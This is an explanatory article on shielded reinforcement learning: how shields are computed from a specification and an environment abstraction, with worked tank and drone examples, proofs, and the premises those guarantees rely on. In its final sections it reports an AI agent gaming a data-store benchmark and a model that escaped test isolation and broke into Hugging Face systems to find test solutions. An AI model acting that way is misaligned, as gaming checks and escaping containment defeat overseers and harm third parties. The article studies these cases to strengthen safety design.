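# Shielded reinforcement learning and the world model its safety depends on

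## Model-free learners, world models and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it learns behaviour that produces a high total reward. Shielded reinforcement learning adds a second program, the shield, which blocks any action that could lead to harm. In the classic form, engineers compute the shield before training starts, using a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The method combines machine learning with formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines.

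### The Markov decision process

Researchers in this area usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set S of states, one of which is the starting state; a set A of actions; a transition function P, which gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

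The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid. Each cell is a state, and the actions are north, east, south and west. A southwest wind makes the outcomes uncertain. When the drone flies north from Cell 4A, it reaches Cell 4B with probability p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into Cell 5B, where there is a building.

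A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is judged by its expected return, the expected value of the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Anyone who knew P and R in full could compute the best policy without flying the drone, using dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of its successors. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing P and R.

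### Learning with and without a transition model

Q-learning is the best-known way to find a good policy under these conditions. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced it, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that it converges. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, in which action a led from s to s′ and earned the reward r, the agent corrects that one entry:

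Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b))

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The "max" term is the highest entry for the new state over all actions b.

Suppose that every entry in the drone's table starts at 0, that α is 0.5, that an ordinary step earns a reward of −1, and that a crash earns −100 and ends the flight. One safe move north from 4A changes the entry for "north in 4A" from 0 to −0.5. If the next move north from 4A ends in the building, the entry drops to about −50, and a policy that picks the highest entry in each state will now avoid north. The table does not contain the wind, the building or the probability p, and it cannot be used to predict which cell the drone will reach next. An agent that learns this way is called a model-free learner. In larger problems a neural network usually replaces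 the table, and Watkins and Dayan's proof, which covers only the table, no longer applies.

A model-based agent keeps the information that the Q-table leaves out. It might record that 19 of 20 flights north from 4A ended in 4B, estimate p at 0.95, and plan with that estimate. This kind of representation is a world model. It describes how the environment changes in response to actions, and a program can query it to predict what would happen next. Watkins and Dayan compared the two approaches and warned that planning as if the current model were accurate has serious drawbacks early in learning, when the model rests on little data. They also thought the approaches differed only by degree. A Q-learner that stores its experiences and replays them repeatedly will, in the limit, choose the actions that a planner would compute from the same data.

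### The safe exploration problem

The table is guaranteed to converge to the correct values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan add that in a random environment, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. Practical learners do not meet this condition exactly, but they all explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one that looks best, to find out what it does. A common rule, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε, and that action can be an unsafe one, such as flying the drone into a wall.

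A penalty for crashing does not solve the problem, because the penalty enters the table only after a crash. Until then, north from 4A looks harmless, and with p at 0.95 it may look harmless for many flights. A model-based agent that has to estimate p from its own flights is no better off. Training does not reliably end the crashes either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) had a Q-learner with a neural network steer a simulated car around a block, with a penalty and a restart after every crash into a wall. Its rewards rose over time, but the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Citing earlier work, Alshiekh and colleagues write that an agent can avoid all undesirable states while it explores only if it has knowledge from outside.

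*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts safety methods into three groups. Reward shaping changes the reward so that safe actions earn more. Constrained methods add a cost function and typically require the agent to keep the expected total cost below a limit. Both depend on what the agent has learned so far, and individual runs can exceed the cost limit because it applies only to the average. Shielding blocks unsafe actions at execution time, so it works from the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything.

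### What a shield does and what it needs

A shield can go in two places in the loop between agent and environment. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses an action. It takes the current state and returns the set of actions that are safe in that state, and the agent picks one of them. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses. It passes on the chosen action unchanged if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues called these arrangements "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding, but the shorter names are now common. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the pre-shield as a function from states to sets of actions and the post-shield as a function from a state and an action to an action.

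Whether a pre-shield or a post-shield is more convenient depends on the learning algorithm. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, called a mask, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. The agent then chooses among the safe actions. A post-shield doesn't need the algorithm to support masks and can even guard an agent that has stopped learning and follows a fixed policy. Its designer has to decide which action replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer mention a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, and the post-shield takes the first safe one.

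Shields are particularly simple to combine with Q-learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions and uses it to restrict a Q-learner. The program keeps the learner's preferred action if it is in the set and otherwise picks the best allowed action according to the Q-values. A shield is meant to interfere only where an action could endanger safety, even though forbidding everything would often be safe too.

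The shield needs two inputs to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. One is the specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. It is independent of the task, so the drone's specification forbids collisions but does not cover parcel delivery. The other is the abstraction, a simplified finite model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. For the drone, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an engineer could leave out the temperature and the position of the destination. The remaining model of the cells, the buildings and the possible effects of the wind is a small world model.

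Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car and a cliff to explain why the specification alone is not enough. The specification forbids going over the edge, but a shield that stepped in only at the edge would be too late. The car has to slow down long before then, and how long depends on how it moves and brakes. That information has to come from the abstraction, which can be coarse and omit probabilities but must allow everything the real environment can do. The algorithm that computes the shield treats the environment as an opponent in a game and permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid the forbidden states, whatever the opponent does.

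### Safety properties and temporal logic

In formal methods, a safety property says that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this exact. If an infinite run of a system violates a safety property, then some finite opening piece of the run has already violated it, and no continuation can repair the damage. "The drone never hits a building" is such a property. So is "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", since after 30 minutes without arrival, nothing the drone does can satisfy it.

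Without a deadline, the requirement becomes "the drone eventually reaches its target", which is a liveness property. No finite part of the flight can prove a violation, because the drone may still arrive however long it has been circling. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, probably because each violation happens at a definite step, and a program can prevent the violation by blocking that step. It is hard to say when a shield should intervene to enforce a liveness property, because the agent might have reached the target unaided a moment later.

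Engineers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic, among them G ("at every step from now on"), X ("at the next step") and F ("at some step, now or later"). Alshiekh and colleagues use it to specify the control of a hot water tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear on the inflow valve each setting must last at least three seconds. One step is one second, and one part of the specification is

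G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

This means that at every step, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. It is a safety property because a run that begins open, closed, open has broken the rule by its third step, and no later behavior can undo the violation. A list of bad states could not express this rule, since an open valve is acceptable in itself and whether it may open now depends on what it did in the last few seconds. A shield that enforces the rule therefore has to keep a short record of the past.

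### Where the idea comes from

Controllers that only forbid actions predate their use in machine learning. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied systems that move from state to state through discrete events, such as a part arriving in a factory or a machine breaking down. A supervisor watches the events and disables some of them. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) distinguishes controllable events, which the supervisor can disable, from uncontrollable ones, such as the breakdown. In its example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can shut every door but one. It must keep the animals out of the same room and make sure they can always return to their starting rooms, while otherwise leaving them as much freedom as possible. It does this by shutting the mouse in as soon as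 the cat leaves its own room, and shutting the cat in as soon as the mouse leaves.

This already contains the main features of a shield, including the requirement to forbid as little as possible. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) says the word "supervisor" was chosen deliberately, because a "controller" in control engineering normally forces a system to do things, while a supervisor only prevents actions. Control engineers did not accept the theory at first. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the main paper.

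The name "shield" came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component to a circuit too complex to verify in full. The component corrects the circuit's output whenever it would break one of a few critical rules. Their example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must briefly have red before green switches from one road to the other. Earlier enforcement methods halted a faulty program or delayed its actions until they were shown to be safe. A traffic light can do neither, so the shield has to correct the output within the same time step, without information about later inputs. Because the shield is built only from the rules, the same one works with any controller design.

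Alshiekh and colleagues then replaced the circuit with a learning agent. Shielding suits learners well because they too are components whose inner workings nobody wants to verify. At about the same time, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method that gets its guarantees from a theorem prover. But the move from circuits to learners also added the premise that the shield has a model of its environment. Bloem and colleagues needed no model of how cars behave because their traffic-light rules concern the lamps, which the shield sets itself. Whether a drone or a car crashes depends on how the environment responds to its actions, and a shield can anticipate that response only with a model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this need for a model the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable wherever the set of safe actions depends on the state of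 the environment.

The need for a model is still the main obstacle to using shields. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has seen little use in everyday reinforcement learning. They have written a software library that fits shields into the standard training tools, but users still have to supply the model.

### Whose model the safety claim relies on

In their grid-world experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues combined a table-based Q-learner, which had no transition model, with a shield computed from a precise abstraction of the same grid. Only the part that learned the route was model-free, since the shield that prevented crashes relied on a model. An agent may also learn its own world model and plan with it, while the shield uses the same model or a different one. Some shields have no model and rely instead on a safety critic, a learned function that estimates future harm directly.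 Whether to call the combined system "model-based" is partly a question of terminology. For safety, it matters more which of these models, if any, the guarantee relies on, and how much of the guarantee still holds if that model is wrong.

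## How a shield is computed from an abstraction

In the classic construction, Alshiekh and colleagues turn the specification into an automaton and write the abstraction, which is the only model of the environment the computation uses, as a second automaton. They combine the two into a game between the agent and the environment. An algorithm then works backwards from the positions where the agent has lost to find every position from which it can stay safe.

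The hot water tank example is small enough to follow by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inflow valve is open, and none if it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, which the agent cannot control. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second with it closed. As specified earlier, the tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent's own task is to reduce the energy used by the heater that keeps the water warm. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that the agent has to discover.

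### The specification as a safety automaton

An automaton reads a sequence of symbols and changes its state with each. A safety automaton has five parts, (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F). Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the starting state. Σ is the set of symbols, which here are pairs (l, a), where l is an observation of the environment from a set L and a is an action from the set A. When the automaton reads (l, a) in state q, it moves to state δ(q, (l, a)). F is the set of safe states, not the temporal operator "eventually". A run of the system satisfies the specification if the automaton never leaves F while reading it. Known algorithms translate any safety property written in linear temporal logic into such an automaton.

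For the tank, the automaton's states record whether the valve is open or closed and for how long, because the valve rule depends on this. Six states are enough, since each position can have lasted one second, two seconds, or at least three. A seventh, the error state, lies outside F, and the automaton enters it when the valve changes too early or the level is out of range. To check the level, the automaton only has to distinguish three readings: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

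### The abstraction as a second automaton

The abstraction has the same form, (Q_M, m₀, Σ, δ_M, F_M), and reads the same symbols. An observer function f connects it to the environment by mapping each environment state s to an observation f(s) in L. Alshiekh and colleagues call the automaton an abstraction of the environment if, for every sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … that can occur in the environment, the automaton stays in F_M forever as it reads (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), and so on.

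Membership in F_M means that what has happened so far is possible, even if it is harmful. For example, a tank that overflows because the valve stayed open too long remains in F_M, because real tanks do that, but a tank that fills up while the valve is closed leaves F_M.

The automaton may also accept behaviour that the real process never shows, so an engineer can write down bounds on the inflow without knowing the actual inflow. An automaton that accepts every sequence would also satisfy the definition, but it would be useless, because it would allow the tank to go from half full to overflowing within a second, and no valve setting would be safe. A good abstraction is as tight as the engineer can make it without excluding any behaviour of the real process.

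### The product game

The two automata run side by side in a game. A position of the game is a pair (q, m) of a specification state and an abstraction state, so the set of positions is Q × Q_M, and play starts at (q₀, m₀). In each round the environment picks an observation l from L, the agent answers with an action a from A, and both automata read the pair:

δ_G((q, m), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a)))

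The agent wins if play stays forever in the set of safe positions,

F_G = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

The first part of the union contains the positions in which the specification still holds. The second part contains those in which the abstraction automaton has left F_M because the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. These positions count as wins for the agent even if the specification has been violated.

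The method would not work without that second part. The environment player can pick any observation, including a level of 100 litres one second after a level of 50. If such a move counted against the agent, the environment could win from every position by making an impossible jump, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the agent only has to succeed in environments that conform to the abstraction. They merge all positions with a contradicted abstraction into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Every action in the paradise state leads to a won position, so a shield that reaches it no longer blocks anything. This can happen in the field if the model is wrong.

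The game for the tank has 602 states once all violations are also merged into one error state. Presumably, 600 of these are the combinations of the six valve histories with a hundred water levels.

### Working backwards to the winning region

Some safe positions are already hopeless, because the environment can force a violation later. The algorithm finds them by removing positions from F_G in rounds:

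W₀ = F_G

W_{k+1} = { g ∈ W_k : for every l ∈ L there is an a ∈ A with δ_G(g, l, a) ∈ W_k }

Here g is a position, and W_k is the set of positions that remain after k rounds. A position remains after a round if, for every observation, the agent has an action that keeps play inside the current set. Each round either removes at least one position or changes nothing, so the procedure must stop. The final set W is the winning region, and the removed positions are the dangerous ones.

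For the tank, this computation takes only three rounds. Each position combines a level in whole litres, from 1 to 99, with one of six valve histories, at a moment when the agent has just read the level and must set the valve for the next second. This gives 594 positions. The first round removes the positions in which the valve rule fixes the next setting and that setting could take the level out of range within a second. These are levels 98 and 99 if the valve opened one or two seconds ago, and level 1 if it closed one or two seconds ago. The second round removes the positions that could lead to these while the agent still has no choice. These are levels 96 and 97 one second after opening, and level 2 one second after closing. The third round removes nothing, because after three seconds the agent may change the valve, and one of the two settings is always safe.

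| Valve history | Dangerous levels (litres) |
|---|---|
| Open for one second | 96, 97, 98, 99 |
| Open for two seconds | 98, 99 |
| Open for three seconds or more | none |
| Closed for one second | 1, 2 |
| Closed for two seconds | 1 |
| Closed for three seconds or more | none |

Nine of the 594 positions are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise report that the agent wins from most states of their game and loses from a few.

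The limits on the valve follow from the table. If the agent opens the valve at level x, the level may be x + 2 one second later. With the valve open for one second, the level must not exceed 95, so x can be at most 93. Direct arithmetic gives the same limit, since three seconds at +2 litres take the tank from 93 to 99, but from 94 to 100, which is an overflow. If the agent closes the valve at level x, the level may be x − 1 one second later and must be at least 3, so x must be at least 4. Three seconds at −1 litre take the tank from 4 to 1, but from 3 to 0. If the agent closes the valve at level 3, the tank may well stay above 0, since perhaps nobody draws any water in those seconds. The shield blocks the action anyway, because the abstraction allows the level to reach 0.

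*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same worst-case view to the delivery drone, turning its grid into a game in which the environment chooses the effect of the wind. The article classes cell 4A as dangerous because the environment can push the drone into the building in 5B whether it flies north or east. The cell is dangerous even though the wind rarely does this. Shields that tolerate a small risk need a different computation, which keeps the probabilities.

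### The output rule

Once the algorithm has found W, the shield itself is simple. It keeps track of the current position g. When a new observation l arrives, a pre-shield gives the agent the list

λ(g, l) = { a ∈ A : δ_G(g, l, a) ∈ W }

After the agent chooses an action a from the list, the shield moves to position δ_G(g, l, a). A post-shield uses the same winning region W but also takes the agent's action as input. It returns a if δ_G(g, l, a) is in W, and otherwise returns another action a′ for which δ_G(g, l, a′) is in W. With two valve settings, the replacement can only be the other one. The post-shield then updates its position using the action the environment received.

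During training, the shield only has to look up whether the next position belongs to this stored set.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that it always leaves the agent at least one permitted action and that no run of the shielded system violates the specification.

The proof is by induction over the steps of a run. Suppose the run starts in W. By the construction of W, every position in it has at least one action that keeps play in W whatever observation comes next, so the list of permitted actions is never empty. These actions lead only into W, so play never leaves it. In every position of W, either the specification automaton is in F or the abstraction automaton is outside F_M. Alshiekh and colleagues define an abstraction so that the real process never drives the abstraction automaton out of F_M, so the specification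 automaton stays in F. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it holds for an untrained network as well as a trained one.

If the starting position is outside W, the method produces no shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements in that case. A tighter abstraction can also help, provided it is still true of the environment.

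Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks only the actions it must. Suppose it blocks an action a after some run. They construct another environment, an MDP whose states pair an abstraction state with an observation, where every continuation that the abstraction allows has positive probability. Because the shield blocked a, the environment player can force a violation after a using only moves that the abstraction allows. The specification is a safety property, so this violation takes a finite number of steps. Those steps have positive probability in the constructed environment whatever the agent does after a, so any shield that allowed a would fail there.

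So the shield is minimal among the shields that enforce the specification in every environment the abstraction fits, but it may not be minimal for the environment in which it operates. Suppose a tank's inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres per second. Opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, since the level could reach only 98.6 in three seconds. The shield blocks it because the abstraction allows 2 litres per second. A loose abstraction therefore restricts the agent more than safety requires, and the proof of minimality does not rule this out.

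In earlier work on circuits, Bloem and colleagues defined minimal interference differently, by how long the shield departs from the circuit's output. Once a violation can no longer be ruled out, their shield may deviate for at most k consecutive steps. If the circuit errs again during that period, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode that still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviation from the circuit's output.

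### Why the abstraction can be small

The abstraction of the tank leaves out the heater, the temperature and the energy price, even though the agent is learning about them, because they don't affect whether the tank overflows. The time needed to compute a shield depends on the sizes of the specification and the abstraction. It doesn't depend on the size of the learner or on features that are irrelevant to safety.

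The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues show how much detail an abstraction can leave out. Their simulated car has a position and a heading in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and the learner receives both. The shield receives only the side on which a wall is less than 60 pixels away, and computing it took two seconds. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the learner sees the images on the screen, while the shield uses only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The experimenters' observer function reads these values from the simulator, a source that a real submarine would not have.

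A shield can safely leave out a feature only if the remaining features evolve independently of it. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) computed a shield that keeps a pole nearly upright on a moving cart. The shield tracks only the pole's angle and angular velocity. It can ignore the cart's position and velocity because neither appears in the equation for the pole's motion. The learner is responsible for keeping the cart near its starting point. In *Uppaal Coshy*, which describes a tool that computes shields automatically, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn that omitting the wrong variable can make a shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only records performance, such as accumulated cost.

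Engineers have to make these decisions for each problem, and Pranger and Könighofer describe the effort as considerable. Users of their library must also supply a function that translates each of the learner's observations into a state of the abstraction. For the grid worlds supplied with it, the library generates the model from the environment's definition, so the model matches the environment by construction, but a physical system has no such definition.

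### Why computing a shield is still costly

The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. Each additional feature multiplies the number of abstraction states by the number of values that feature can take, and the product with the specification automaton multiplies it again. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports shields for environments with billions of states and adds that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's library, which stores every state individually, is limited to small state spaces.

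Computing a shield is harder when the state is continuous. The usual approach is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state. The abstraction then has a transition from cell C to cell C′ under an action if any point in C can reach any point in C′. This is safe because it overestimates what the system can reach, but the overestimates accumulate over many steps. In the 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues describe a point that circles a round obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, every cell contains some point from which the next step leads into a cell already marked unsafe, so the algorithm eventually marks every cell unsafe. The same happened with the balanced pole on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, but a grid of 30 by 30 was fine enough to avoid it.

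Finer grids can require a lot of computation even with two variables. Another example in the same paper is a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion by hitting it, which it can do only when the ball is at least four metres up. With height and velocity as coordinates, the grid needed 520,000 cells. Computing the shield took 41 hours with a method that rigorously bounds where each cell can lead, and 19 minutes with one that simulates the motion from sample points in each cell. The ball's mechanical energy, mgp + ½mv² for mass m, gravitational acceleration g, height p and velocity v, stays constant in free flight. Using energy instead of height reduced the grid to 650 cells and the computation to 1.3 seconds. Finding such a coordinate requires insight into the physics. For the pole, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant, so they had to fit a curve instead.

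Sampling saves computation but weakens the safety guarantee. An abstraction must allow everything the real process can do, but sample points can miss a transition. In the 2025 paper, Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their transition system contains too few transitions, and they check the result statistically. None of 10,000 simulated two-minute runs of the ball under the trained, shielded agent ended in a violation, which puts the risk per run below 0.00053 with 99% confidence. This is good evidence of safety in the simulator, but the correctness proof no longer applies as it stands.

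Their tool also needs a rule for a ball that leaves the grid. Counting this as safe gives a more permissive shield. That choice resembles the paradise state but lacks the same justification, because Alshiekh and colleagues award the agent a win when the environment does something impossible, whereas a fast ball really can leave the grid. Counting the outside as unsafe avoids this problem, and the resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast.

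### Proof instead of search

A parallel line of work avoids the grid by proving safety directly from the differential equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate it with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The statement to prove has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Init describes the permitted starting conditions. Ctrl is the set of choices open to the controller, and Plant is the motion of the train until the next choice. The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that Safe holds after every possible run. Here Safe is x ≤ e, where x is the train's position.

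At each choice, the train can brake with deceleration B or accelerate with A, and the next choice comes after at most T seconds. Braking is always permitted. Acceleration is permitted only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where v is the current speed. The first three terms give the position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last is the distance the train then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T one second, the train may accelerate only if at least 241 metres remain. It could stop from its present speed within 200.

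The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true through every round of control and motion. For the train, the main part of the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time. The invariant plays the same role as the winning region, since the controller can preserve it from any state that satisfies it. The game algorithm finds the winning region by exhaustive search for one set of numbers. In the theorem-proving approach, a person typically supplies the invariant and guides the proof in an assistant such as KeYmaera X, and the result holds for all positive values of A, B and T. The condition on acceleration can then serve as a shield for a learning agent. Fulton and Platzer developed this technique in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, together with a runtime check on the equations of motion.

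## What is guaranteed, and on which premises

A correctness proof for a shield concerns a formal model, whether the shield comes from a safety game or from a theorem prover. Applying the proof to a real tank or a real car takes further premises. Alshiekh and colleagues state three assumptions: the environment behaves like an MDP, somebody has constructed an abstraction of it, and the learner accepts the shield's state as part of its input. Other premises are implicit in their definitions. Written out, the argument needs six:

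1. The abstraction allows everything the real environment can do.
2. The specification covers the harm that matters.
3. The shield reads the relevant state correctly and in time.
4. Every action passes through the shield, which can replace or refuse it.
5. The run starts in the winning region.
6. The computation of the winning region, and the program that uses it, are correct.

Therefore, no run violates the specification, whatever the learner does. This step does not use the premise about harm, which is included because a run can satisfy a specification and still hurt somebody.

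None of the six premises concerns the learner's knowledge or goals. The assumption about the learner's input matters for learning, but the safety proof doesn't use it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that with a post-shield, the learner receives only the state of the environment as input and needs no indication that a shield exists.

### Objections to the premises

A proof within a model cannot show that the model includes everything the world can do. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the classic statement of this problem, that a correctness proof relates a program to a model and leaves open how the model relates to the world. Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, recalls one of Smith's cases, the American early warning system that in 1960 mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack. Such a program would still have raised the false alarm even if engineers had proved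 it correct against a model of the sky that included missiles but no moon.

In 1988, James Fetzer called program verification a category error, because programs run on physical machines and theorems are about abstract objects. Paulson (2025) rejects this in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, alluding to how well mathematics works in the physical sciences. Fetzer's argument seems too broad, since it would also count against the calculations used to design a bridge.

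Smith's point stands, but a shield's model does not have to be correct in every detail. The tank's abstraction only has to bound the inflow, and an engineer can support the upper limit of 2 litres per second with the width of the pipe and the pressure in the mains. This is a different requirement from accurate prediction. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone. A model that forecasts the water level to a tenth of a litre on 999 days out of 1,000 still fails as an abstraction if the inflow reaches 3 litres per second on the remaining day.

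The specification can be wrong even if the model is right. A blog post by egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." Omissions are especially dangerous when a program searches for high scores. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to speed up a data store. It raised the throughput about sixfold by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had thought it necessary to write down that the store must keep whatever values a client supplies. The tank's specification has gaps too. It allows a learner to save energy by leaving its users with lukewarm water.

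The usual reply is to keep the specification small. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) observes that geofences, workspace bounds and speed limits are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. They are easier partly because they guarantee less, since a geofence keeps a drone inside a boundary but does not protect the people there. Automatic translation from plain language into formulas is not yet reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that the formulas are mostly well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Somebody has to compare the formula with the intention, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that for requirements written in natural language, this comparison depends on human judgement because no computation can decide it.

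A shield also acts on readings, which can be wrong. If the tank's gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield permits opening the valve and the level can reach 101. A late reading can cause a similar failure. Suppose the valve has been closed for several seconds and the shield receives a one-second-old reading of 2 litres. It permits another second with the valve closed, although the tank may now hold 1 litre and be empty a second later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about control barrier functions, formulas that keep a controlled machine within a safe set.

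A designer can account for a known sensor error in the model. With a gauge accurate to within 1 litre, the shield must block the valve from opening at readings above 92 instead of 93. When sensors show only part of the state, a designer can use a conservative shield, which permits only some of the safe actions. Computing an exact shield in this case is hard or even undecidable. Both remedies require a bound on the sensor error, like the gauge's 1 litre, and a neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has no such bound.

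When a valve is controlled through a single wire, anyone can check whether all actions pass through the shield. This is harder to ensure for agents with many ways to act. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a comparable guarantee for the software layer through which a language-model agent affects other systems. Their proof assumes that every externally visible effect goes through the verified interface, a premise they call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, and they recommend isolating the process as well.

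An incident in July 2026 shows how such a premise can fail. According to Krentsel and colleagues, an OpenAI model was supposed to be isolated during a test, but it exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy for software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's solutions. Krentsel and colleagues classify the supposed isolation as a false assumption in the evaluators' model of the environment. The premise is about the routes to the outside, not the agent's aims, but a capable agent with the wrong aims can find a route the designers missed.

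If the readings are right, the shield can easily check the starting position by looking it up. But after an interruption such as a power cut, a restarted shield has lost its record of when the valve opened. With the valve open and 97 litres in the tank, it can't determine whether the valve opened one second ago, which would make the position dangerous, or three seconds ago, which would make it safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to define a fallback for positions outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest available action. The proof doesn't cover such a fallback, though it may well help.

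The remaining premise is that the winning region was computed correctly. A solver can contain bugs, and shortcuts such as sampling can miss transitions. But checking a winning region is easier than finding one. A second, independent program can go through the stored set once and confirm that each position is safe and that, for every observation, some action leads back into the set. Krentsel and colleagues call an error at this stage an evaluation gap, where the checker accepts a program that breaks the requirements within the model. Of the gaps they describe, it is the only one they think can in principle be closed in general, by a sound proof and a trustworthy proof checker.

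### Replacing the learner, then the tank

A simple test shows what the guarantee depends on: change one part and see whether the conclusion survives.

Suppose a program that picks valve settings at random replaces the trained learner. If the tank holds 93 litres and the program opens the valve after it has been closed for a while, the level three seconds later is 99 litres in the worst case. The shield then permits only the closed setting, and the tank doesn't overflow.

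If the random program is replaced with one designed to flood the building, and that program has a perfect model of the plumbing, it opens the valve whenever the shield allows but can raise the level to at most 99 litres. If it tries to run the tank dry instead, the level falls to 1 litre and then the shield forces the valve open. With a pre-shield, the program might ignore the list of allowed actions and send a forbidden one, so the software that executes actions has to reject anything not on the list. Moon and Varshney build this kind of substitution into their proof by representing the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action. They prove that the layer around it enforces the policy in every case.

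If the original learner is kept but the real inflow is 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, because it computed that limit from an inflow of at most 2. If nobody draws water, the level rises to 96, 99 and then 102 litres, 2 more than the tank holds. The inflow in the first second already contradicts the abstraction, so the shield enters the paradise state, in which it blocks nothing. By then, no choice can satisfy the whole specification, because closing the valve early breaks the three-second rule and leaving it open overflows the tank.

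Computing the shield with the true inflow would restore the guarantee, whereas more training would not. The shield would then block the valve from being opened above 90 litres, again protecting the tank from both the random program and the destructive one.

### Three ways a guarantee can rest on something

Saying that safety "rests on" a component can mean that the proof uses a premise about it, that it stops a harmful action in a particular run, or that a user must check its accuracy before relying on the system. With a random learner and a true abstraction, these three meanings are consistent. The proof uses the abstraction and the other five premises, the shield stops harmful actions, and the user must check the shield's model, specification and connections but can ignore the learner.

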